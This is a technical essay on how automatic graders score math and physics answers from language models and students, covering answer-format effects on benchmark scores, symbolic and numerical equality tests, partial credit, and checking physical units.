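Training can change how a model writes its answers as well as how many it gets right. The post describes this effect, found during the development of CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning. CRISP gives one copy of a model an instruction to be concise and trains another copy to imitate it without the instruction. This shortened Qwen3-8B's typical response on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 2,050.

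The trained model also used less LaTeX, writing 1/2 where it had written `\dfrac{1}{2}` before, and it often gave its answer on an "Answer:" line with no box. The three scorers then produced very different estimates of the training's effect.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, text match | 18.55 | 84.97 | 35.05 | 84.17 |
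| Line or box, text match | 78.15 | 85.70 | 71.73 | 84.55 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | 94.53 | 91.00 |

Depending on the scorer, the same training appears to raise the smaller model's score by 66 points, raise it by 8 or lower it by 3. The gains come largely from the model adopting a format that the text-matching scorers can handle. Much of the loss comes from Math-Verify failing to extract some answers in that format. Outside LaTeX, its default settings pick up numbers and arithmetic but miss answers such as "north", the letter B, or a set written in plain text.

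To fix this, the post adds a second pass that takes the text after "Answer:", puts it in a box and runs Math-Verify again. This pass marked as correct another 129 of the smaller trained model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the larger one's, raising their scores to about 96.2% and 96.5%. It added at most 0.73 points for the untrained models. When both formats are accepted, the smaller model's drop in score after training shrinks to less than one point, and the larger model's drop becomes a gain of at least one point.

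The post recommends using the same scorer before and after training. This is necessary but not sufficient, because in these results each of the three original scorers gave a misleading comparison even when applied consistently. The scorer must also handle both formats. The second pass has a loophole because it accepts a response if either the box or the "Answer:" line is right. If the two disagree, the response has given alternatives and should fail.

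Format changes can account for much of the apparent progress. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example solutions, and concluded that most of the improvement came from matching the expected format rather than better reasoning.

### What to ask for and what to disclose

The safest format to request is usually the one the model already uses. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post from the same project, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off. On MATH-500, the models scored 80.5% to 83.3% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, and almost as well with no format instruction. They scored 39.1% to 60.4% when the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line and the scorer searched for that line.

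Extraction explains only part of that drop. Across all the tests, the scorer missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of responses from the smallest model and 2.7% from the largest. Counting those answers as correct still left every model well below its score with boxes. Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason less well. That is possible, but part of the remaining gap could come from how the answers were compared, because the "Answer:" scorer required an exact text match while the box scorer accepted some equivalent forms.

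A prompt should ask for one final answer, in one box, with no alternatives. Evaluators should test the format on a few dozen responses from every model they compare, since a format that works for one model may fail for another. If they keep the full responses, they can score them again later, as Hugging Face did.

The same benchmark can be scored in different ways, so its name does not identify the scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *MATH*, a public implementation of the test, offers three scorers: a language model, a SymPy comparison and a simple text match. The documentation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes a reward function that uses Math-Verify only if it is installed, so the same script can grade differently on two computers. Even the name "Math-Verify" is not specific enough, because the release list in Kydlíček (2025), *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical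 answers*, shows 17 versions in the library's first year.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* recommends publishing the prompt, the extraction rule, the comparison method and the library version. Xin would add the runtime, which is the supporting software the parser needs. It would also help readers judge a score if they knew how many responses the scorer extracted nothing from and how many comparisons crashed or timed out. Both counts should be reported separately for each model, because a total could hide a problem that affects only one model.

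## Testing whether two expressions are equal

The parser produces two expression trees, one for the response and one for the key. The table below lists STACK's equality tests from strict to loose, including one that ignores variable names. Each test also accepts everything the tests above it accept. The key in the table is √(2gh), from the falling-ball question.

| Test | Differences it ignores | Example it accepts |
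|---|---|---|
| Identical trees | None | √(2gh) |
| Equal up to reordering | Order and grouping in sums and products | √(2hg) |
| Algebraically equivalent | Any difference in form | g√(2h/g) |
| Equivalent after renaming | Form and the names of variables | √(2ax) |

If the key is x² + 2x + 1, the reordering test accepts 2x + x² + 1 but rejects x² + x + x + 1, because the test does not collect like terms.

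Renaming variables helps when a solution contains arbitrary constants, which a student may call A and B where the key has a and b. STACK tries every way of pairing up the variables. Since n variables have n! pairings, it allows at most four variables, or 24 pairings. The test is risky in physics, where letters have fixed meanings. If the key for a density is m/V, the wrong answer V/m passes because swapping the two letters turns it into the key. The question author can prevent this by listing the variables that must keep their names.

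Algebraically equivalent answers can still deserve different marks. In one example, students must differentiate sin² 2x, and the answer key is 4 sin 2x cos 2x. Bradford and colleagues would give 0 to a student who enters d/dx(sin² 2x), which only restates the question, and 0.8 to one who enters 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x, which leaves some arithmetic undone. They would give 0.7 to 2 sin 2x cos 2x, which is wrong by a factor of two.

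One proposal is to sort the rules of algebra by what the question is testing. If the grader only has to apply a rule such as a × b = b × a to get from the student's answer to the answer key, the student loses no marks. If it has to combine numbers, the student loses part of the mark. If it has to differentiate, the student hasn't answered the question. A teacher would have to redo the sorting for each topic, because arithmetic that is incidental in a calculus course is what an earlier course tests.

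### Simplifying the difference to zero

The usual test for algebraic equivalence subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result and checks whether it is zero. Suppose someone works out how long the ball takes to fall, √(2h/g), and multiplies by g to get its speed. The checker then has to simplify

g√(2h/g) − √(2gh)

Since g is positive, the checker can move it inside the root as g². The first term, g√(2h/g), becomes √(g² × 2h/g), which is √(2gh). The difference between the two expressions is therefore zero, and the answer passes.

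That step fails if g and h are both negative, because the two expressions then have opposite signs. A checker therefore needs information about which values are possible. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 physics problems with formulas as answers, sets SymPy to treat every symbol as positive, which makes simplification faster. This is reasonable for masses and lengths, but a coordinate or an electric charge can be negative, and the checker would then wrongly accept |x| for x.

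Simplification can also fail outright. The expression

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10)

comes from *Ars Magna*, Girolamo Cardano's sixteenth-century algebra book, and equals 2. To see why, write √108 as 6√3 and multiply out two cubes:

(√3 + 1)³ = 3√3 + 9 + 3√3 + 1 = 6√3 + 10

(√3 − 1)³ = 3√3 − 9 + 3√3 − 1 = 6√3 − 10

The two cube roots are therefore √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, which differ by 2. To show this, a simplifier would have to recognise 6√3 + 10 as a perfect cube or use some other method. STACK's main test can't establish the equality, so it rejects this correct answer if the key is 2. The documentation suggests adding a numerical test when the answer is known to be a number. That test would pass here, since the cube roots are 2.73205 and 0.73205 to five decimal places.

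If the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, they are equal, provided that every rule the simplifier used is valid for the values in question. If it doesn't, they may still be equal, but most checkers mark the answer wrong. To reduce the risk of rejecting correct answers to the research problems in CritPt, Zhu and colleagues built a grader that tries SymPy's built-in comparison and then simplification. Where those weren't enough, they wrote extra code for the structure of the particular answer.

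### Equations, inequalities, sets and systems

Two equations can be equivalent even though their left-hand sides differ, so a grader can't compare them by subtracting one left-hand side from the other. STACK moves everything in each equation to one side and divides one result by the other, without solving either equation. If the ratio is a number, the equations have the same roots, repeated the same number of times. For example, 2x = 2 and x = 1 become 2x − 2 and x − 1, whose ratio is 2, so they match. But (x − 1)² = 0 and x = 1 have the ratio x − 1 and don't match, because the root is repeated in only one of them.

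This rule can be too strict in physics. Conservation of energy for the falling ball gives ½mv² = mgh, which most people would simplify to v² = 2gh. The rule counts these equations as different because the ratio contains m. That is formally correct, since the first equation also holds at any speed when m is zero. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking for v, which makes the answer an expression rather than an equation.

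STACK converts inequalities into the sets of real numbers they describe. It therefore treats a > 1 and x > 1 as the same answer, so a question author who requires a particular variable needs a stricter test. For sets, STACK puts both expressions into a standard form and compares the resulting text.

For systems of polynomial equations, STACK uses Gröbner bases, a standard way of rewriting such systems, to test whether two of them have the same solutions. Suppose the answer key is the pair vt = 90 and (v + 5)(t − ¼) = 90, and a student writes d for the distance and adds d = 90. The extra variable makes the two systems different unless the question author's code first replaces d with 90. The test also doesn't check whether the student has solved the equations, so a student asked to solve them could hand them back unchanged and pass.

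### Richardson's theorem

No improvement in simplifiers can remove every failure. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that some families of expressions have no complete test for equality. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states the result for all expressions built from:

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- the variable x
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another)
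- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every expression E in this class, whether E equals zero for all x.

Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, connects a variant of the theorem to homework graders. His argument starts from polynomial equations such as x² + y² = 25, for which one wants whole-number solutions. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. Now take any polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and form

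L = −2 + 4p² + G × (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. At whole-number points all the sines are zero, so L is −2 if the point solves p = 0 and at least 2 if it doesn't. Away from those points, G makes L large. L is therefore negative somewhere only if p = 0 has a whole-number solution.

Suppose the key is L and a student answers |L|. The two are the same function exactly when L is never negative, which is true exactly when p = 0 has no whole-number solution. A grader that always marked this answer correctly could therefore determine whether p = 0 has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do for every p.

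The theorem has little effect on everyday grading. It rules out a perfect test for the whole class, but it doesn't make any particular pair of answers impossible to compare, and few people submit anything like L. For polynomials, expanding both and comparing the coefficients is a complete test. The theorem also doesn't explain the failure on Cardano's expression. Poonen describes a procedure, due to Alfred Tarski, that decides whether any statement about real numbers involving only addition, multiplication and order is true. Cardano's identity can be written as such a statement, so a method exists, but STACK's main test doesn't include it.

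A student could still deliberately write a correct answer that is hard to check. Bradford and colleagues imagine a student who expands (x + 1)² correctly but writes the coefficient of x as the largest n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. That number is 2, but the checker would need Fermat's Last Theorem to confirm it.

The difficulty in Richardson's theorem is confirming that two expressions are equal. If two expressions in his class differ at one point, they also differ at all nearby points, because the functions are continuous. A program that keeps trying new points with increasing precision will therefore eventually find a difference if there is one, but it will search forever if the expressions are equal.

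### Random substitution

WeBWorK picks random values for the variables, evaluates the response and the key, and compares the results within a small tolerance. It repeats this at only a few points. Bradford and colleagues sum up the rule as "if it's true at five points it's true", and they call the technique "unreasonably effective" for calculus and the courses before it. One clear disagreement is enough to reject the response. Agreement at every tested point is only evidence that the expressions are equal, but for polynomials the strength of that evidence is known.

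The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns a polynomial P that is not identically zero and has total degree d, the largest sum of exponents in any term. Choose a value for each variable independently and at random from a finite set S, with every member equally likely. Then

probability that P = 0 ≤ d/|S|

where |S| is the number of members of S. With one variable, this follows from the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The lemma gives the same bound for any number of variables.

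To apply the lemma, let P be the response minus the key. If the response is wrong, P is not identically zero, and the lemma limits the chance that the response passes anyway. For degree 10 and a million possible values, that chance is at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. A second independent trial squares the bound, giving one in ten billion.

The guarantee requires exact arithmetic and test values that nobody can predict. If a grader always used the same five points, x₁ to x₅, anyone who knew them could add (x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃)(x − x₄)(x − x₅) to the correct answer and still pass. The guarantee also applies only to polynomials. The function sin πx is zero at every whole number, so a checker that sampled only whole numbers would accept x + sin πx as equal to x, no matter how many of them it tried.

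Testing equality at sampled values is fast enough to use while a model is still writing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) presents a checker that extracts equations from a model's working and evaluates both sides at sampled values. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time.

### Where sampling misleads

The choice of values matters as much as the number of them. A checker that samples only positive values can't distinguish √(x²) from x, because they differ only when x is negative. At x = −3, for example, they equal 3 and −3. The checker is right to accept either expression if x is a length, but not if x is a velocity along a line, because √(x²) drops the sign that gives the direction.

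Sampling too widely can make a checker reject a correct answer. √a × √b equals √(ab) when a and b are positive, but at a = b = −1 the usual software conventions give −1 for the product and 1 for the single root. The disagreement comes from branch cuts, the places where software switches between the possible values of a root or logarithm. If a and b are masses, a checker that samples negative numbers could reject a correct formula. The question should state the range of each variable, and the checker should sample from that range.

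Some points give no usable value. The expressions (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 agree everywhere except at x = 1, where the first divides by zero. The checker should discard such a point and draw another. Points close to a pole, where a formula's values grow without limit, are also unreliable. Near x = 1, for example, 1/(x − 1) can be so large that rounding errors exceed the tolerance.

Rounding can make equal expressions give different values even at points that look harmless. The formulas (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal, but at x = 10⁻⁸ ordinary computer arithmetic rounds cos x to exactly 1, so the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Rounding can also affect symbolic tests. STACK's documentation describes a case in which its algebraic test fails to match 452 with 4.52 × 10².

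If the tolerance is too loose for the range of values sampled, the checker can accept expressions that are not equal. The classical kinetic energy ½mv² and the relativistic formula differ by less than one part in 100 million at 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's orbital speed. A checker that samples speeds only up to that value and allows an error of one part in a million will accept the classical formula in a question about relativity. Including some speeds near that of light would expose the difference.

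### When the checker reaches no verdict

A short expression can become very large when expanded. For example, (a + b + c + d)¹⁰⁰ expands to 176,851 terms. STACK therefore tries to factor the difference between the two answers instead of expanding it, and checks whether any factor is zero. But factoring can also be slow, as with x¹⁰⁵ − 1, and so can applying trigonometric identities to sin(100k). An author can switch off either step, which makes the test weaker but less likely to run out of time.

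Every practical checker needs a time limit. Zhu and colleagues allow 30 seconds by default, and more where the expert who wrote the problem asked for it. A slow comparison can finish on a fast computer but time out on a busy one, so the same answer may get different marks.

Recording a timeout as a wrong answer hides whether the model or the software failed. Qiu and colleagues give zero whenever an error occurs while formatting, converting or comparing an answer, and attribute such errors to the model's incorrect formatting. That is fair if the model failed to write a formula, but not if it wrote a correct one that the software couldn't process.

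Elimelech and colleagues use a checker that distinguishes four outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the checker can't evaluate it, or time runs out. "Holds" means that the numerical values matched, which they point out is not a proof. The checker interrupts the model only when an equation fails.

A grader can leave an answer undecided when it can't tell whether two expressions are equal. Suppose it accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, rejects 250 and reaches no verdict on 50. If its verdicts are right, the true score lies between 70% and 75%, so reporting only 70% would present the lower limit as the measured score. The missing verdicts probably won't be spread evenly across models, because the grader will time out more often on answers from a model that leaves its formulas long and unsimplified. A numerical test may settle some of the 50, and the grader can send the rest to a language model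 or a person.

### Answers that are true but incomplete

Testing only the values in an answer cannot reveal that others are missing. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a problem that asked for every value of a that gives a function a maximum of 3 on an interval. The correct answer is {0, 2}, but the system under test proposed only a = 2. Its checker substituted 2 into the condition, found that the condition held, and passed the incomplete answer.

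Yin distinguishes correctness (every proposed value satisfies the condition) from completeness (every value that satisfies the condition is proposed). Substitution tests only correctness. To test completeness, the checker has to solve the equation itself and compare its solutions with the response, which works only if it can find them all. A full answer key makes this easier because the grader can compare the response with the stored set {0, 2}. Graders are tempted to use substitution mainly when there are too many correct answers to store.

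Linear algebra has many such questions. If (1, 2, 3) is an eigenvector of a matrix, meaning that the matrix only scales it, then so is (17, 34, 51). Bradford and colleagues show how to check a complete family of solutions to a set of linear equations without storing them all. For the equation x + y + z = 3, a student might answer (1, 1, 1) + a(1, −1, 0), where a is any number. If substituting a = 0 and a = 1 gives two solutions, as it does here, then every point in the family is a solution, because the equation is linear.

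The checker then counts the independent directions in the student's solution. Three unknowns and one independent equation give a plane of solutions, which needs two directions. The student gave only one, which describes a line. Adding a second direction, such as b(0, 1, −1), would complete the answer.

Yin also tested whether a set of such checks helps a model solve problems. The system split each problem into parts, solved each part, checked the results with SymPy and combined them. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same language model alone solved all 20 every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests. Yin attributes the poor results mainly to the model splitting problems wrongly, so the checker was verifying answers to the wrong questions.

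The experiment was small and used one model, whose perfect baseline left no room for improvement. Elimelech and colleagues started from lower baselines and did find a gain. They ran three open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each. When a check failed, their program showed the model which line was wrong and let it continue from there. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for another and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. Almost all the improvement came in answers where a check had failed, which supports their explanation that the corrections caused it.

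The two results are compatible because Yin's system changed how the model approached every problem, while Elimelech and colleagues' system intervened only after the model made a detectable error. A sound equality test seems to help when it catches an error the model can repair, but it can't compensate for a badly divided problem. Neither experiment measures how often the checker would misgrade a finished answer.

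### Partial credit

An answer that is missing a factor of two fails a yes-or-no test, just as a meaningless formula does. Some benchmarks instead award partial credit based on the tree edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one expression tree into the other. Each change can insert, delete or replace one node, which is a number, symbol or operation.

Qiu and colleagues simplify both formulas, count the changes and divide by the number of nodes in the key's tree to get a ratio r. The score is

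- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

Suppose a question asks for a ball's kinetic energy and the answer key is ½mv². The key's expression tree has six nodes: the product, ½, m, the power, v and the exponent 2.

| Response | Changes | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² | 0 | 100 | None |
| mv² | 1 | 43.3 | Too large by a factor of two |
| −½mv² | 1 | 43.3 | Wrong sign |
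| ½mv³ | 1 | 43.3 | Not an energy |
| ½mv | 2 | 26.7 | Not an energy |

The middle three responses get the same score, although a physicist would judge them very differently. Forgetting the ½ is a slip, whereas ½mv³ doesn't have the dimensions of energy. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all nodes equally and ignores whether a formula is physically possible.

A long physics formula is often a sum of terms with separate meanings, such as the contributions of a charge and an external field to an electric potential. Leaving out a whole term is in a sense one mistake, so each node beyond the fifth in a deleted or inserted branch counts as only 0.6 of a change. Omitting a ten-node term therefore counts as 8 changes instead of 10.

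*CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to equations, inequalities, intervals, tuples and matrices. *ERBench* (2026), which tests programs that discover equations from data, divides the number of changes by the combined size of both trees. One change between two five-node trees gives a distance of 0.1 on this scale and 0.2 on Qiu and colleagues' scale, so readers can't compare the figures directly. *ERBench* describes a simpler measure, the share of subexpressions that the two formulas have in common, as easier to interpret.

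Partial credit in a benchmark is meant to extract more information from each problem. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems with their score are worth about 1,500 with yes-or-no marking, based on relative uncertainty, the standard deviation of a model's score divided by the score itself. This measure favors partial credit, because giving points for wrong answers raises the score and so lowers the ratio even if it doesn't help tell models apart. They acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that raising the maximum for an imperfect answer from 60 to 70 makes the benchmark appear even more efficient.

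Their figures also allow a more direct comparison, dividing the gap between two models' scores by its standard error. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at their high settings, the gap is 2.0 standard errors with yes-or-no marking and 1.8 with partial credit, so partial credit separates them slightly less well. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's much weaker GPT-4o, partial credit increases the gap from 13.4 to 16.7 standard errors, equivalent to using about 1.6 times as many problems. The two marking methods also rank the models almost identically. Partial credit can help when most answers are wrong, but the evidence for a threefold gain is weak.

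Qiu and colleagues suggest adding a dimensional check. It would catch ½mv³ and ½mv, but mv² and −½mv² would still get the same score.

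## Checking physical units

A dimensional check tests whether two answers describe the same kind of quantity before the checker compares their sizes. For a formula, the checker assigns each symbol its dimensions in mass (M), length (L) and time (T), then works up the expression tree to find the dimensions of the whole. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, raising a quantity to a power multiplies its exponents by that power, and a sum is valid only if all its terms have the same dimensions. Kinetic energy, ½mv², has the dimensions M L² T⁻². The wrong answer ½mv³ has the dimensions M L³ T⁻³, so the checker can reject it without any algebra.

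When the answer is a number with a unit, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the number from the unit.
2. Break the unit down into base units, with an exponent for each.
3. Compare the exponents with the key's, and reject the answer if they differ.
4. Convert both quantities to the same unit.
5. Compare the numbers, using the tolerance band.

For example, km/h is a length divided by a time, and 1 km/h is 1000/3600 m/s. The response 17.5 km/h is therefore 4.861 m/s, which is 0.2% above the key of 4.85 m/s. The table shows the procedure applied, with a 1% tolerance band, to three responses to the falling-ball question and three to a question whose key is 2.5 kJ.

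| Key | Response | Dimensions | Converted value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.85 m/s | 17.5 km/h | L T⁻¹ | 4.861 m/s | Pass |
| 4.85 m/s | 485 cm/s | L T⁻¹ | 4.85 m/s | Pass |
| 4.85 m/s | 4.85 m/s² | L T⁻² | None | Fail |
| 2.5 kJ | 2500 J | M L² T⁻² | 2.5 kJ | Pass |
| 2.5 kJ | 0.694 Wh | M L² T⁻² | 2.498 kJ | Pass |
| 2.5 kJ | 2.5 kW | M L² T⁻³ | None | Fail |

A grader that compared only the numbers would get all six wrong.

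An algebra system that treats 0 m as a product will simplify it to 0 and lose the unit. According to STACK's *Scientific Units*, STACK therefore stores the number and the unit as a pair, so that 0 m and 0 s remain distinct.

### Convertible units and exact units

STACK lets question authors choose whether to accept an equivalent answer in a different unit, such as 17.5 km/h when the question asks for m/s. The Units tests convert both answers to base units if the student's unit differs from the teacher's. The UnitsStrict tests do no conversion and require the teacher's unit, which suits questions that test unit conversion.

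STACK's *Units* lists what the convertible tests do with a set of trial answers, including these:

| Student's answer | Teacher's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 g | 0.025 kg | Pass |
| 26 g | 0.025 kg | Fail, inaccurate |
| 0.025 g | 0.025 kg | Fail, with advice to check the units |
| −9.81 m/s | −9.81 m/s² | Fail, incompatible units |
| 12.3 | 12.3 m | Fail, no unit |
| 0.0 km/s | 0.0 m/s | Pass |
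| 0.0 m | 0.0 m/s | Fail, incompatible units |

The exact tests are much stricter. In STACK's *UnitsStrictRelative*, even 0.0 km/s fails against 0.0 m/s, although both describe an object at rest.

Other homework systems work similarly. In an example from WebAssign's *Set Units Partial Credit for a Section*, the answer key is 1 mile, so 1760 yd, 5280 ft and 1.609 km are correct and 1 mi² is not. PrairieLearn uses pint, a Python library that defines units and converts between them. PrairieLearn's *pl-units-input element* has a converting mode, an exact mode and a mode that grades only the unit.

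Several systems give partial credit. WebAssign can give some credit for a wrong number with a compatible unit, and PrairieLearn can split the credit between number and unit in its exact mode. The *InexactValueWithUnits problem tutorial*, for a chemistry extension to WeBWorK, lists default weights of 50% for the value, 25% for significant figures and 25% for the unit. But if the question names the unit, a student can earn the unit's share by copying it.

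### Different quantities with the same dimensions

Different quantities can have the same dimensions. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, and the sievert adjusts that energy for how harmful the type of radiation is. Both are joules per kilogram, but one gray of X-rays corresponds to one sievert and one gray of alpha particles to 20. A purely dimensional check would treat the two units as interchangeable, so Nusrat's grader for MedPhysBench, which also uses pint, has a separate rule to distinguish them.

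Torque and energy raise the same problem, since a newton-metre and a joule are both kg·m²/s². WeBWorK's *Units* defines the joule as N·m, so a dimensional check based on that definition would wrongly accept 12 J for a torque of 12 N·m. Writing an energy of 12 J as 12 N·m is legitimate, because work is force times distance. An exact-unit test would reject both answers. A better rule for a torque question is to accept any compatible unit except those reserved for energy.

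Electrical engineers use volt-amperes for apparent power and watts for real power, although the two units have the same dimensions. STACK appears to follow this convention, because it reduces kilojoules to kg, m and s but leaves volt-amperes unchanged.

The opposite problem arises when two units have different dimensions but can describe the same sample. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of nM, a unit of molecules per volume, and mg/mL, a unit of mass per volume. Converting between them requires the substance's molar mass. For table salt, at 58.44 g/mol, 0.5 mol/L is 29.2 g/L. A general-purpose grader doesn't have the molar mass and will reject 29.2 g/L if the reference answer is 0.5 mol/L, so the question should specify molar or mass concentration.

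### Temperatures

Most unit conversions only multiply by a constant, so a 1% tolerance accepts the same range of speeds in m/s as in km/h. Converting Celsius to kelvin also adds 273.15, so the same percentage tolerance accepts a different range of temperatures on each scale. At 25 °C (298.15 K), a 1% tolerance is about ±3 K if calculated in kelvin but only ±0.25 °C if calculated in Celsius.

Suppose the key is 25 °C and a student answers 27 °C. The answer is 8% too high in Celsius but 0.7% too high in kelvin, so a relative tolerance between those values would reject it in Celsius and accept it in kelvin. A grader that converts only when the units differ would therefore reject 27 °C but accept 300.15 K, which is the same temperature. If the key is 0 °C, a relative tolerance in Celsius accepts only an exact match.

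A percentage tolerance can be too wide for temperatures in kelvin. Ran and colleagues convert between Celsius and kelvin in their atmospheric science benchmark and allow an error of 5%. If the correct answer is 288.15 K, a typical temperature at the Earth's surface, this tolerance accepts answers from about 0.6 °C to 29.4 °C. A fixed tolerance, such as 0.5 K, avoids these problems. PrairieLearn lets question writers attach a unit to the tolerance, such as 1 cm for a correct answer of 1 m.

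Temperature differences need a different conversion from temperatures. A temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 K or 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K or 18 °F. Both are written "10 °C", so the answer key has to record which one the question asks for. In a compound unit such as J/(kg·°C), the degree always means a difference, so the number is the same in J/(kg·K).

STACK lists one temperature case as still to be fixed. Its test rejects 142.8 C as incompatible with 415.9 K, probably because it interprets C as coulombs.

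### Percentages, logarithmic units and angles

If an interest rate rises from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 25%. Someone who answers "1%" probably means one percentage point, but software usually reads the percent sign as division by 100 and cannot distinguish a percentage-point change from a relative one. The question has to specify which change to report, and should also specify whether to write the answer as a percentage or a fraction. The grading prompt in *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) tells an LLM judge to accept 0.5 for 50%, which is right if 0.5 is a fraction. But if the question says "answer in percent", 0.5 could mean half a percent.

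Logarithmic units also distort a relative tolerance band. A level in decibels is 10 log₁₀(P/P₀), where P is the power and P₀ a reference power. A 1% band around 60 dB allows 0.6 dB either way, so the power can be 15% too high or 13% too low. Around 0 dB the band again has no width. For pH, 1% of 7.00 is 0.07, which corresponds to an error of about 17% in hydrogen ion concentration. A fixed tolerance in decibels or pH units is easier to justify. The reference power matters too, since 30 dB relative to a milliwatt and 0 dB relative to a watt are both one watt.

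The radian is a ratio of two lengths, so software often treats it as the number 1. It then interprets 30 without a unit as 30 radians and rejects it when the correct answer is 30°. WeBWorK accepts expressions in place of numbers but takes the arguments of trigonometric functions in radians, so a student who types 10*sin(30) for a force of 5 N actually enters −9.88 N.

Rotation is harder to handle. One turn per second is a frequency of 1 Hz and an angular speed of 2π rad/s. If the radian counts as 1, both units reduce to s⁻¹. A grader that relies on dimensions will then convert 1 Hz to 1 rad/s, which is wrong by a factor of 2π. Keeping the radian as a separate base unit would prevent this, but the grader would then need exceptions for formulas such as the one for arc length, where radians multiplied by metres give metres.

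### Symbols with more than one reading

The grader parses a unit by looking up each symbol in a table, but the table's definition of a symbol may differ from what the person meant. The second column below comes from WeBWorK.

| Symbol | WeBWorK's reading | Another common reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ångström, a length | Ampere, which WeBWorK writes as amp |
| C | Coulomb | Degree Celsius, which WeBWorK writes as degC |
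| lb | Pound, a force | Pound, a mass |
| lbf | Foot-pound, an energy | Pound-force |
| ms | Millisecond | Metre times second |

Physics textbooks often write a speed as 4.85 m s⁻¹. Many graders delete spaces when normalising text, which turns this into 4.85 ms⁻¹, or "4.85 per millisecond", and a correct answer fails the dimension check. The grader should separate the unit from the number and parse the unit before removing any spaces.

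The slash is also ambiguous. WeBWorK allows one slash per unit and puts everything after it in the denominator, so J/kg*K means J/(kg·K). In most programming languages, the same text would mean (J/kg)·K. Parentheses or negative exponents remove the ambiguity where the grader accepts them.

Capitalisation can change a unit by a factor of a billion, as with mHz and MHz. STACK distinguishes between the two, and suggests both if a student types mhz. According to Pearson's *Units for numerical responses*, the company's Learning Catalytics system ignores case, which helps a student who types KG but means that capitalisation cannot distinguish a milliwatt from a megawatt. For chemistry questions, Pearson's *Accepted units for numeric value with units* tells authors to write out "molal", a measure of concentration, because its usual symbol, m, would be confused with the metre.

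STACK reads the first h in hh as the prefix "hecto", so it treats 2.0 hh as 200 hours, or 720,000 s. Declaring units in a question also reserves letters that its author might want for variables. For example, F then means the farad and can't be used for a force.

The conversion factors in the table also need checking. WeBWorK lists the atmosphere as 1.01 × 10⁵ Pa, 0.3% below the exact value of 101,325 Pa. If the grading code uses that figure, the rounding error alone will take up almost a third of a 1% tolerance.

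### When the unit is missing

*AutoVerifier* (2026) builds grading rules from examples. One rule covers bare numbers, given without units. It was built from a question that asked for a torque in newton-metres, where the answer key was 6.79 Nm and the response was 6.79. The rule accepts a bare number only if the question fixes the unit and the response has a single final value. It gives no verdict if the response has several final numbers or an unsupported unit.

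If the question leaves the unit open, a grader could still reasonably accept 4.85 without a unit. Someone working in km/h would have written 17.5, so a number that matches the key probably came from the same unit. Rejecting it would also lower the scores of models that tend to omit units, even if their physics is sound. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) instruct their language-model grader to accept numerically correct answers that lack units. Ran and colleagues convert units only when both the response and the key include one.

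The argument for rejecting an answer of 4.85 with no unit is that it is not a speed, and a grader that accepts it is completing the answer with the key's unit. Accepting it also treats people unequally, because someone who worked in centimetres and wrote 485 would fail despite making the same omission. For students, handling units is part of what the course teaches. In a forum post, *Option to require units (eg, meters) in numerical quiz answers*, a physics professor reports that students' work with units in exams improved dramatically once their homework required them, though this is one teacher's impression, without figures.

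Homework systems mostly hold students to the teacher's use of units. STACK requires a unit if the teacher's answer has one and forbids it otherwise, which catches students who attach a unit to a pH. When a unit is required, its input box rejects a bare number as invalid instead of accepting it for a lower mark. Wiris' *Create partial scoring when units are missing* shows teachers how to give partial marks for answers without units.

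A student can correct an entry that the input box refuses, but a model usually gets one attempt at a benchmark question. It therefore seems fairer for the question to name the unit and for the grader to accept a bare number. The grader should still check any unit the response gives, instead of deleting it as the Minerva team did. Checking only that a unit is present is not enough. *Physics-R1* (2026) adds a small bonus to a model's training reward if the response contains units that SymPy recognises, even if they are wrong, so 4.85 m/s² could earn the bonus.

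### How often unit checks go wrong

Nusrat tested MedPhysBench's grader by rewriting the reference answers in other units. The grader accepted all 7,334 answers in equivalent units and rejected all 8,234 in incompatible ones, so its conversion code works for the units the benchmark uses. However, these cases repeat a small number of conversions, because the benchmark uses only about 15 units, none of which is a temperature or logarithmic unit.

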